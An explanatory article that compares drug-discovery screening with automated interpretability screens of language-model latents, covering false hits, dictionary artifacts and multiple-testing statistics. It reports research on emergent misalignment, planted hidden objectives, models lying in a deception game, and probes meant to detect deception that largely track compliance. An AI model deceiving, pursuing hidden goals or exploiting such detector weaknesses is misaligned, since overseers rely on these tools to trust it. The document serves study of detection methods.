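# False hits and tool artifacts in automated large-scale interpretability screening

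## How drug screening and feature screening work

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks produce their outputs, by examining the numbers inside them. A single analysis tool can split a large language model's internal state into millions of components, too many to inspect by hand. So researchers automate the search. They run the same test on every component, keep the few with the highest scores, and study those closely. When the purpose is safety, they test for signs of deception, a hidden goal or other behaviour that a developer would want to catch before release.

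Since the 1990s, drug discovery has used *screens*, which are tests run automatically on a very large set of candidates to pick out a few for closer study. A *hit* is a candidate whose score passes the screen's threshold. Many hits are false, and chemists have developed methods for dealing with them. Nobody appears to have published a detailed account of how those methods carry over to language models, so parallels between the two fields are inferences unless attributed to a named source.

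### A drug screen

A drug screen needs a *target*, usually a protein that matters in some disease, and a *library* of compounds that might act on it. Coussens, Sittampalam and colleagues (2018), in *Assay Guidance Manual*, trace the method to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when chemists learned to make hundreds of molecules in parallel and libraries passed 100,000 compounds. Labs then began using robots and plastic plates with 96, 384 or 1,536 tiny wells, each holding one small experiment. *Screening of Big Pharma's Library against Various in-house Biological Targets* reports that large companies now have libraries of several million compounds. Approved drugs that started from screening include the diabetes drug sitagliptin and the blood thinner rivaroxaban.

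The test is called an *assay*, a mixture that gives a measurable signal, often light or colour, depending on whether the target is working. *Whole Cell Luminescence-Based Screen for Inhibitors of the Bacterial Sec Machinery* describes a simple example, a search for compounds that stop bacteria from exporting proteins. The bacteria gave off light when export worked. On each 96-well plate, column 1 held only solvent, column 12 held a chemical known to reduce the signal, and the ten columns between held the test compounds. Any compound that brought the light below 0.8 of the solvent-only average counted as a hit. On a trial plate, one compound gave a marginal 0.74, then 0.16 at ten times the concentration, which is consistent with a real inhibitor.

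Drug screens often measure the target's activity indirectly. In *Identification of inhibitors of the Salmonella FraB deglycase, a drug target*, the target enzyme made nothing that absorbs or emits light, so the researchers added a helper enzyme and measured a change in light absorption further down the chain of reactions. A compound that blocks the helper gives the same reading as one that blocks the target.

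Researchers also have to choose a threshold for hits, which can be a fixed level of effect or one calculated from the screen's statistics. *Gametocyte-specific and all-blood-stage transmission-blocking chemotypes discovered from high throughput screening* describes a malaria screen of 119,059 compounds in which the threshold was the average activity plus three standard deviations. This was equal to 41% inhibition, and 960 compounds (0.81%) passed. Rockefeller University's *Preparing for High-Throughput Screening* advises laboratories to define a hit and plan the follow-up tests in advance, since thousands of hits are of little use to a laboratory that can't follow them up.

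Most of the filtering in a drug screen happens after the first pass. Abdalla, Forghany and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of novel small molecule inhibitors of ETS transcription factors*, screened about 400,000 compounds against a family of proteins that switch genes on by binding to DNA, and that many tumours misuse. Fluorescent tags on the protein and the DNA gave a signal when the two were close together, and the signal fell when a compound kept them apart. The team set the cut-off at 50% inhibition and took 2,706 compounds forward. An independent repeat confirmed 277 of them, of which 83 gave more than 50% inhibition. The team then measured potency at seven concentrations, removed compounds that also acted on an unrelated DNA-binding protein, and used a statistical model to remove other suspect compounds. After a chemical analysis of the samples, four compounds were left, or about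 one in 680 of the 2,706. Coussens and colleagues call this kind of sequence a "testing funnel".

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, typically thousands of them, called *activations*. Activations depend on context, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

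The obvious unit to study is the single neuron, one entry in such a list. But *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) recounts that earlier researchers found most neurons to be "polysemantic", meaning that each is active in largely unrelated contexts. How far this is true is now disputed. The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a model represents a concept as a *direction*, a particular mixture of many neurons. Here, a *feature* is a property or concept that the model itself represents.

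To find such directions researchers train a *dictionary*, usually a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation h into a code z, a list much longer than h in which nearly every entry is zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the code. In the notation of Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies:

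z = f(h)

ĥ = b + Dz

Here f is the encoder, D holds the directions, one per column, and b is a constant offset. Each entry of z is a *latent*. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise a loss, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. Ω(z) penalizes codes that are not sparse, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Ω(z) is commonly the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries.

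A toy example shows what the penalty does. The activation is h = (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The bias b is zero and λ is 0.1.

- The code z = (3, 4, 0) rebuilds h exactly, because 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4). The error is 0, the penalty is 0.1 × 7, and the loss is 0.7.
- The code z = (0, 0, 5) also rebuilds h exactly, because 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). The penalty is 0.1 × 5, and the loss is 0.5.

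So the code with one active latent has the lower loss, although both neurons are active. The loss is slightly lower still for z = (0, 0, 4.95), which rebuilds h as (2.97, 3.96) with an error of 0.0025 and a penalty of 0.495, for a total of 0.4975. The L1 penalty has shrunk the latent below its correct value, a side effect that Lamsiyah and colleagues note. Some newer designs control sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and JumpReLU learns a cut-off below which a latent counts as off. In the toy case, the dot products of h with the three directions are 3, 4 and 5, so a TopK autoencoder limited to one entry keeps the 5.

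Real dictionaries have tens of thousands to millions of latents. In those that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 latents were active on any one token. The loss contains no term for meaning, so a low loss doesn't show whether a latent corresponds to a feature of the model.

### How latents get their labels

A newly trained latent is identified only by an index number. Another language model usually writes its *label*, a short description of what the latent responds to. Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline to generate these labels. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model under study and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, an *explainer* model, Llama 3.1 70B, then received 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and described what the excerpts had in common. They estimated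 the cost at $200 per million latents.

A label depends a good deal on which excerpts the explainer is given. Many pipelines use the excerpts on which the latent is most active. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written this way are specific but miss much of what activates the latent more weakly. Excerpts drawn from the full range of activation strengths give labels that cover more but are sometimes too broad to be useful. Some latents yield few or no excerpts. In one dictionary of 131,000 latents, an average of 15% per layer were never active in the sample.

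The next step is to score the label, by asking whether a reader who has only the label can predict what the latent does. The older method, *simulation*, has a *scorer* model guess the latent's strength on every token and then correlates the guesses with the real values. It is expensive. Paulo and colleagues proposed several cheaper methods, of which two matter most here:

- In *detection*, the scorer gets the label and a set of excerpts, and picks out the excerpts in which the latent is active.
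- In *fuzzing*, the excerpts come with certain tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks fall on the tokens that activate the latent.

Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree, which can help show what is wrong with a label. For example, a label that names the right words but the wrong contexts can do well at fuzzing and worse at detection. Human ratings of 81 labels had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the automatic scores loosely follow human judgement. With Llama 70B as scorer, detection costs about $588 per 100,000 latents and fuzzing about $676, roughly thirty times the cost of writing the labels.

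All three scores concern the text that activates a latent. Some latents are easier to understand by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe one that pushes the model towards words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of what activates it. Detecting this kind of effect requires an intervention.

### Probes, steering, ablation and circuits

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. An accurate probe does not necessarily show that the model uses this information. Lamsiyah and colleagues make this point about predictors in general.

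*Steering* means adding a direction d to the model's activations h while it generates text, so that h becomes h + αd, where α is the strength. If adding a supposed "sarcasm" direction makes the answers sarcastic, that is evidence that the direction affects behaviour. The text becomes incoherent when α is too high, so experimenters usually cap the share of incoherent answers.

In *ablation*, the reverse of steering, researchers remove a component, for instance by setting a latent to zero, and see what the model can no longer do. Steering and ablation are both *interventions*. A null result from ablation is hard to interpret because another pathway may perform the removed component's function.

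A *circuit* is a set of connected components proposed as the mechanism of a behaviour. Proposing a circuit is a stronger claim than listing active latents because it includes how each component affects the next, and those links need separate tests.

### A safety screen

To run a safety screen with these tools, researchers choose a behaviour and collect texts that show it and texts that don't, or take a model that has it and a model that doesn't. They rank every latent by how differently it responds to the two, read the labels of the top-ranked latents, and report those that look relevant. Anthropic explains the appeal of comparing two models by analogy with software, where a programmer who has to approve an update reads the 50 lines that changed rather than the million that didn't.

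Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran a screen of this kind at OpenAI, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained further on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They gave GPT-4o 44 prompts before and after such training and ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their average activation had risen. They kept the top 1,000 and steered the original model with each one. Then they adjusted the steering strength for each latent so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and kept the 10 latents that produced the most misalignment. They interpreted the latents only after this selection. They named the one with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" latent. Steering away from it also suppressed the bad behaviour in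 the misaligned models.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the exercise on four open-weight models, with two changes. Their comparison model had also had further training, on harmless answers from the same field. A latent that rises merely because the training text was medical or legal should therefore rise in both models and cancel out. The score for latent i was

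Δᵢ = (mean activation in the misaligned model) − (mean activation in the aligned model)

The team also changed the order of work by reading the latents' labels before steering. They took the 200 latents with the largest rise in each field and the 200 with the largest fall. Most of the labels had no obvious connection to alignment. The team picked around 30 latents per model by hand, choosing labels about jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm and similar topics, and steered only with those. One in five induced misalignment. A latent's position in the ranking didn't correlate with the effect of steering, which is a problem for a method that begins with a ranking. The labels did help, though. In three of the models, the team also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200. These produced misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.06% to 0.20%, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen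 ones. The drawback of reading labels first is that a latent with a poor label never reaches the steering test. Wang and colleagues avoided this by steering with all 1,000 of their latents.

Other screens automate the reading as well. *SAFER* (2025) studies a reward model, which scores answers during training, and contrasts the preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset. GPT-4o rated the selected latents for relevance to safety, and *SAFER* kept only those with the top score of 5. *AuditBench* (2026), which uses no contrast, takes the 50 most active latents at each token over 50 prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 filters out the merely grammatical latents and the incoherent groups, and the rest go to an AI agent that is auditing the model.

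Screens like these can work very well when the target is narrow and the comparison is clean. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted hidden objectives in two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand, and ranked latents by how much more they responded to the objective than to control texts. The latent for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. Auditors of real models have no planted answer to check against, but developers still use the approach on them. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has a section on comparing the model's internals during training.

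Set side by side, the stages of the two kinds of screen line up fairly well. The pairing is an inference.

| Stage | Drug screen | Safety screen |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Compounds in a library | Latents in a dictionary |
| Object of the search | An effect on a target protein | A link to a behaviour, such as deception |
| Test | Assay with a light or colour readout | Difference in activation between contrasting texts or models |
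| Threshold | Fixed level of effect, or a statistical cut-off | Often a fixed number from the top of a ranking |
| Follow-up | Repeat runs, several concentrations, other assays | Reading labels, steering, ablation |

The two kinds of screening differ most in the threshold row. A drug screen that requires 50% inhibition may find no hits, but a feature screen that keeps the 200 top-ranked latents will return 200 whatever the model contains.

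## What makes a hit false

A *false hit* is a hit that lacks the property researchers built the screen to find. This definition leaves open what that property is and how the candidate scored well without it. Chemists have worked on the second question for decades, so their vocabulary comes first.

### Three kinds from chemistry

*Nuisance compounds in cellular assays* (Dahlin, Auld and colleagues, 2021) proposed standard names for compounds that mislead a screen, since the field had never agreed on any. It distinguishes three cases, and each has a counterpart among latents.

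*Statistical false positives* score well once and fail on a retest. Dahlin and colleagues attribute them to experimental problems such as pipetting errors, unstable reagents or odd behaviour in the wells at the edge of a plate. In interpretability screening, the counterpart is a chance correlation. Among millions of latents, some will be more active on a sample's deceptive texts by luck. Running the model again on the same texts would reproduce the same numbers, so a retest needs new texts.

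*Artifacts* change the readout without affecting the biology. Suppose cells make a green fluorescent protein when a gene is on, and the screen looks for green wells. A compound that itself fluoresces green will pass. Dahlin and colleagues cite a screen of 315,000 compounds in which every primary hit was such a compound. Repeating the screen would not have exposed them, because they fluoresce every time.

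For latents, the measuring tool is the dictionary, which can create a candidate that matches nothing in the model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a model that represents colour and shape separately. A dictionary can use fewer active latents by devoting one to "red triangle", just as the toy dictionary did better with one diagonal direction than with two separate ones. Similarly, a latent for "dishonest doctor" might appear even if the model only represents dishonesty and doctors separately.

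The remaining compounds have real but nonspecific activity. In a search for drugs that kill cancer cells, any compound that tears cell membranes will look promising. Dahlin and colleagues note that such a compound can still be a true positive in a given assay if it produces the desired readout through a mechanism the researchers weren't looking for. They also warn that good drugs can act nonspecifically at high enough concentrations. This is a reason to worry about steering a model at high strength.

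Chemists call a compound *promiscuous* if it is active in more assays than expected. The cause may be an assay artifact or specific binding to several targets, which can be useful in a medicine (Bajorath, Greenlee and Lowe, 2014, *Activity artifacts in drug discovery and different facets of compound promiscuity*). The counterpart in interpretability is a latent that is active on many unrelated things. Some "dense" latents are active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens, and researchers long suspected that they were artifacts. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that they reflect real signals in the model, including the position of a token in the text. A position latent could still be a false hit in a deception screen, ranking high only because the deceptive texts happened to be longer.

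### Wrong labels and unused information

Two further kinds of false hit matter more for latents than for compounds.

One kind of false hit is a real latent with the wrong label. Chemical screening has no exact parallel, because chemists usually know which compound they are testing. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, discusses a latent that Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The name fits only when the latent is very active, which is less than 10% of the times it is active at all, by the post's rough reading of a graph.

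Probes can carry wrong labels too. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes that earlier researchers had trained to detect truth, lies or deception. In one test, the model faced a sum such as 7 + 6 and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong answer in square ones, so the true answer always broke the instruction. The team scored each probe by how reliably it ranked true answers above false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39. They were tracking something closer to compliance than to truth. (The exception scored 0.96 here, but ranked answers backwards on some other tests.)

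Chemistry has a close equivalent of the wrong label, in which a real effect is given the wrong explanation. Researchers found the compound remodelin by its effect on the shape of cell nuclei, and thought it worked by blocking an enzyme called NAT10. Dahlin and colleagues report that later work found remodelin did not block NAT10's activity in cells.

The other kind of false hit is information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. For example, after a model processes a false alibi, several layers might encode that the alibi is false, even though no later computation depends on this information. A researcher who found it might wrongly report that it affects the model's behavior.

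### The four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sorts the same territory differently. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Where Dahlin and colleagues classify candidates, this paper classifies what goes wrong in the inference. It treats an explanation e as a simplified model of the network, which has to answer questions q about it. The error of an explanation is

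L(e) = average over q of D(true answer to q, answer given by e)

where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Researchers choose the questions, the set of explanations they will consider, and D. Four things can then go wrong:

- Estimation error. The data are finite, so the explanation that looks best may not be. Results vary with the sample or the random seed, or nobody corrects for the number of tests.
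- Misspecification. Even the best explanation in the set has a large L.
- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations share the lowest L.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim. The researchers measured one thing and made a claim about another, for instance by reporting that a probe can read a concept as evidence that the network computes it.

Non-identifiability is the least familiar of these, and the paper illustrates it with a small example. Components A and B each copy the input, and the output is on if either of them is on. Someone who removes B sees no change and concludes that A alone produces the output. Someone who removes A concludes the same about B. More data of this kind cannot resolve the disagreement. Forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which rules out the explanation that only B matters. Doing the same to B rules out the other explanation.

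The two lists overlap only in part. A chance correlation is an estimation error. Wrong labels, unused information and promiscuous latents reported as specific are mismatches. A latent created by the dictionary fits best under non-identifiability, because in the toy example both codes rebuilt the activation exactly and only the sparsity penalty favoured one of them.

Misspecification is a fault of the whole library, so it doesn't correspond to any one kind of false hit. If a model's deception is spread over hundreds of directions, no single latent represents it, and a screen that ranks single latents will return false hits however carefully it is run. The equivalent in chemical screening is a library that contains no active compound.

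*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* does not apply its demands to exploratory work, which exists to generate hypotheses. The first pass of a screen is exploratory. A ranked list of 200 latents, most of them irrelevant, is acceptable as long as nobody presents it as 200 findings.

### Three hard cases

Whether a hit is false depends on the claim someone makes about it, so the same latent can be a true hit for one claim and a false hit for another.

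| Latent | True hit for the claim that | False hit for the claim that |
|---|---|---|
| Active on stories about lying | the model represents lying as a topic | the model is lying now |
| Active only on the word "wait" | the model registers that word | the model is reconsidering its reasoning |
| Detects deception but doesn't drive it | deception is taking place | suppressing the latent will stop it |

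*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap between lying as a topic and lying as an act, using a game designed to make lying the winning move. All 38 models tested lied about their secret role at least once. In one public set of dictionaries, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not activate in most of the examples, although a latent for secrecy did so reliably. The team also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 deception-related latents, but it kept lying. Suppressing a latent about bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas. Some models played only a couple of games and the team calls its findings preliminary, so they can't be used to estimate how often such labels fail.

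*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), however, trained probes on pairs in which the model makes the same statement about the world after an instruction to play an honest person or a deceptive one. Because the content is identical, the probe has to pick up something else, which the paper concludes is intent. But von Klinski and colleagues included two earlier probes built on much the same contrast, and these scored 0.07 and 0.17 on the bracket test. The apparent signal of intent may be, at least partly, a response to instructions.

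A latent that tracked the model's own false statements would still not settle the matter. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They describe three look-alikes:

- A conditioned reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
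- Role-play. A model told to play a liar may simply be following the script.
- A changed belief. A prompt can shift what the model treats as true, so that a statement which contradicts its usual answer is sincere.

Some researchers argue that the field lacks examples that can be confidently labelled as strategic deception. Without such examples, nobody can say which hits from a screen for strategic deception are true.

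The "wait" latent is the easiest to judge. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for a genuine reasoning latent. It must respond to reasoning much more than to other text, stay inactive when other text merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic. A latent that responds only to "wait" can meet the first condition but fails the other two. Steering can mislead here because strengthening the latent may make the model write "wait" more often, changing the style of its answers without affecting any process of reflection.

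A latent that makes the model more likely to produce "wait" is a true hit for a claim about what leads to the word, regardless of what text activates the latent. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) selected latents for their influence on whether the model produces "wait", then steered with them to see how the reasoning changed.

Whether a latent that detects deception without causing it counts as a false hit depends on its use. A reliable sign of deception is enough for monitoring, but a developer who wants to remove the behaviour needs a cause. The latent may also be a reliable sign only in the scenario where it was found. In a second experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues, on insider trading, the latents that best separated compliant from non-compliant responses had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These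 latents might serve as a warning in that scenario, but there is little reason to expect them to work in a different one.

### The case for borrowing triage

*Triage* is the ordered series of tests that decides which hits researchers pursue, set aside or drop. The case for borrowing it from drug discovery runs as follows:

1. Candidates with the desired property are rare.
2. Many false hits are systematic. They come from the method of measurement and return on a repeat.
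3. Tests with different sources of error expose many of these false hits.
4. Screens of latents share these conditions.
5. So a series of such tests should raise the share of true hits among the latents that survive.

Rarity is the easiest to accept. Fewer than 1% of compounds passed even the first threshold in the malaria screen, and Wang and colleagues narrowed 2.1 million latents to ten.

False hits are systematic because a screen keeps whatever scores well, and a compound that interferes with the readout reliably scores well. Hu, Yi and colleagues (2024) write in *A Collection of Useful Nuisance Compounds (CONS) for Interrogation of Bioassay Integrity* that high-throughput screening "naturally concentrates nuisance compounds". Feature screens seem to concentrate latents that respond to superficial cues in the same way. Ma and colleagues found that inserting a few associated tokens into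 ordinary text activated 45% to 90% of the candidate "reasoning" latents, depending on the setting.

Further tests help expose false hits only if they fail in different ways. *Identification of Compounds That Interfere with High‐Throughput Screening Assay Technologies* describes the standard method at AstraZeneca, an assay that contains everything except the target protein. A compound that is still active there can't be working through the target. However, Dahlin and colleagues warn that nuisance compounds can also produce positive results in follow-up assays, including those that measure physical binding. A poison that looks like an inhibitor in a test tube may seem confirmed in cells because it kills them.

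Hits are easier to check in interpretability than in chemistry, because researchers can read or change any activation in a model whose weights they have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that some useful controls require no more than a single run of the network.

### Does a latent exist apart from the tool?

The most serious objection is that chemical and interpretability screens do not share the relevant conditions. A compound exists apart from the assay, so a chemist can weigh it, purify it and send it to another laboratory to test the same thing. A latent, however, exists because someone trained a dictionary, and a different training run might not have produced it.

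There is good evidence that dictionaries trained from different random seeds often learn different sets of latents. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) cites earlier work that found this, and treats it as a challenge to the idea that each model has a single dictionary to discover. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), stability would require two independent runs, given unlimited data, to yield nearly the same directions and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't guarantee this.

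"The same latent" can mean several things. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) lists four things one might compare: the latents' directions, the inputs that activate them, their effects on the output, and their verbal explanations. These comparisons can give different results. For example, two latents can share a direction but never be active together, or have perfectly proportional activations but unrelated directions.

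A better-trained dictionary wouldn't necessarily help either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when some other latent is. But concepts are often nested this way. Every white lie is a lie, for example, so an optimal dictionary can't have one latent for all lies and another for white lies alone, even if the model represents both.

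A defender's simplest reply is that people make compounds too. Chemists synthesized most of the compounds in a modern library, and nobody considers a molecule a false hit because it is synthetic. Some candidates are even made by accident during preparation. Dahlin and colleagues note that extracting compounds from natural sources can create chemical artifacts that weren't in the organism. On this view, a candidate should be judged by whether it has the claimed effect on the target.

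Once training ends, a latent's direction is also a fixed vector in the model's activation space. Another laboratory can add that direction to the model's activations, remove it, or measure it on new text without retraining the dictionary. The objection is therefore weak against claims about effects, such as "steering with this direction makes the model deceptive".

The objection has more force against the claim that a latent is one of the model's own concepts. The defender can treat the latent as a lead and test the claim by other means, such as a probe or a dictionary trained from another seed. A latent that reappears is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but it could still be an artifact. If a distortion follows from the training objective, as Dorrell's result implies for nested concepts, every dictionary trained with that objective will tend to reproduce it, much as a fluorescent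 compound glows on every plate.

The objection does weaken one part of the analogy, the hit rate. Chemists can count their candidates, so their hit rate has a definite meaning. But the number of latents depends on the size of the dictionary, and a larger dictionary may split a single latent for punctuation into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Three hits may then be one finding counted three times, so the hit rate depends on the dictionary as much as on the model.

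## Why most hits are false when true targets are rare

A test can be right about 99% of latents and still produce a list of hits that is more than 99% wrong. This happens when very few latents have the property. Three numbers determine how bad the problem is:

- The base rate, π, is the share of all latents that have the property.
- The sensitivity, s, is the share of those latents that pass the test. Another name for it is recall.
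- The false-positive rate, f, is the share of the remaining latents that pass anyway.

*Precision* is the share of hits that are true:

precision = sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose a dictionary has a million latents, 100 of which are relevant to deception, and a screening test has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The test flags 80 of the relevant latents, but it also flags 9,999 of the other 999,900, which are false hits. Its precision is 80 / 10,079, or about 0.8%.

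Better sensitivity barely helps. A test that found all 100 relevant latents would have a precision of 1%. What matters is the false-positive rate, and it has to be very low:

| False-positive rate | True hits | False hits | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | about 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 80 | about 100 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 80 | about 10 | 89% |

The table is optimistic because it holds sensitivity at 80% throughout. Researchers usually lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, which also loses true hits. In the screen by Wang and colleagues, the ten latents they finally kept ranked 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573 out of 2.1 million. A cut-off at 200 would have lost six of them. Their cut-off at 1,000 kept all ten, but they also had to test the other 990 by steering.

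The number of hits is also very weak evidence that any latents are relevant. If none of the million latents were relevant, the same test would return about 10,000 hits instead of 10,079. Even if the latents were independent, the total would vary by about 100 from one sample of texts to the next by chance alone.

### Correcting for many tests

A *null* latent has no real association with the label, such as "deceptive" or "honest", that the researchers gave each text. Most standard methods for setting a threshold across many tests start from a *p-value*, the probability that a null latent would score at least as high as the candidate by chance.

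If someone tests m null candidates and accepts every one with a p-value below α, the expected number of false hits is m × α. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at the usual level of 0.05, which yield about three false discoveries. A million tests at that level yield 50,000.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides α by the number of tests. For a million latents, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 5 × 10⁻⁸, which keeps the chance of any false hits at or below 5%. But a latent must score about 5.3 standard errors above zero to pass, compared with about 1.6 in a single test, so the correction misses many weaker effects.

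Some effects are strong enough to pass a strict correction for multiple testing. Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Glyph*, trained sparse autoencoders on the internal representations of medical AI models that had processed CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results. They tested whether each of 4,285 latents predicted each of 141 later diagnoses. Of these 604,185 associations, 4,463 passed the Bonferroni threshold of 8.28 × 10⁻⁸. In a separate group of 3,667 patients, 69.3% of the 4,463 replicated, as did 74.3% in a larger group of 17,224 at another site. The failures aren't all false hits, since a smaller group of patients gives less power to detect a real association.

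When a screen's hits will be tested further, it is usually enough to limit the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false hits among all hits. Avoiding even one false hit is stricter than necessary. *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) gives the example of a procedure that limits this rate to 10% and makes 100 discoveries. Roughly speaking, one can expect at most 10 of them to be false.

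The most common method for this is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. With m latents and a target rate q, it works as follows:

1. Calculate a p-value for each latent.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with q × 1/m, the second smallest with q × 2/m, and in general the k-th smallest with q × k/m.
4. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its limit.
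5. Report the first k latents as hits, including any that missed their own limit along the way.

For example, take ten latents and a target of 10%, so that the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. The four smallest p-values are 0.002, 0.025, 0.028 and 0.035, and the other six are above 0.1. The second p-value is above its limit of 0.02, but the fourth is below its limit of 0.04, so the procedure reports all four. Bonferroni at the same 10% level would report only the first.

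If the procedure reports k latents, it has accepted p-values up to qk/m. At most m latents are null, so at most about m × qk/m = qk of them should fall below that limit by chance, which is a share q of the k hits.

In the million-latent example, a list of 80 hits would have a limit of 0.1 × 80 / 1,000,000, or 8 × 10⁻⁶. This is close to the false-positive rate in the last row of the table, which gave a precision of 89%. The procedure arrives at such a threshold without requiring the base rate.

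These corrections are routine in genetics but still unusual in interpretability. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, lists multiple-testing methods for circuit validation as something statisticians could still develop.

### How many shuffles a p-value needs

To calculate a p-value, researchers have to know how null latents score. Textbook formulas often assume a roughly bell-shaped distribution, which is doubtful for latents that are zero on most texts and occasionally large. A *permutation test* avoids this assumption by randomly shuffling the labels "deceptive" and "honest" among the texts, recalculating the latent's score, and repeating this many times to show what scores arise by chance.

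Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the correct formula for B random shuffles, of which b score at least as high as the real labels:

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1 / (B + 1), however strong the effect. If a screen tests a million latents and only one is a true hit, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% requires a p-value of 0.1 × 1 / 1,000,000, or one in ten million. Reaching it takes about ten million shuffles. The language model runs only once, because shuffling changes the labels, not the activations. But ten million shuffles for each of a million latents still means computing ten trillion scores.

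With only 1,000 shuffles, no p-value can be lower than about 0.001, so Benjamini–Hochberg would yield no hits unless about 10,000 latents had that minimum p-value.

Many researchers have used b / B instead, which can give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth show that with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even if none has any real effect. No correction can remove these false hits, because zero is below every threshold. A screen of a million latents with the same number of shuffles would produce about 1,000 of them.

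The number of texts also limits how small a p-value can be. With ten deceptive and ten honest texts, there are only 184,756 ways to assign the labels, so no amount of computing can produce a p-value near one in ten million. Reaching that level takes at least thirteen texts of each kind.

Researchers can reduce the computation by running a few shuffles on every latent and many more on the promising ones, or by pooling the shuffled scores of all latents into one reference distribution. Pooling assumes that null latents behave alike, which is questionable when some are active on half of all tokens and others on almost none.

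### Selection and near-duplicates

A hit's score is usually higher than its real effect. Every score is the sum of a real effect and random error, and keeping only the highest scores tends to select latents whose error was positive. Among a million independent null latents with normally distributed scores, the highest score will be nearly five standard errors above zero, even though that latent has no real effect.

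The remedy is to choose latents on one set of texts and measure them on another. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) did something similar with conversations between people and language models. It looked for associations between labels and measurements of the conversations, then retested them on 50 conversations set aside in advance. The effects shrank by a median of 23%. Selection may not explain all of the shrinkage, since the retest conversations also seem to have contained subtler cases of manipulation. In the retest, 35 of 111 associations were significant, against about 6 expected by chance, which confirmed that some of the signal was real.

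Near-duplicate latents can turn one finding into several hits, which also distorts the error rate. Suppose a screen reports 20 hits, of which 18 are near-copies of one genuine latent and two are unrelated false hits. The error rate is 10% if every latent is counted, but two thirds if the 18 near-copies are counted as one finding. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) describes the same difficulty in genetics, where variants close together on the genome tend to occur together. Researchers often interpret a hit as a region of the genome but calculate the error rate for single variants, and the result can be completely misleading.

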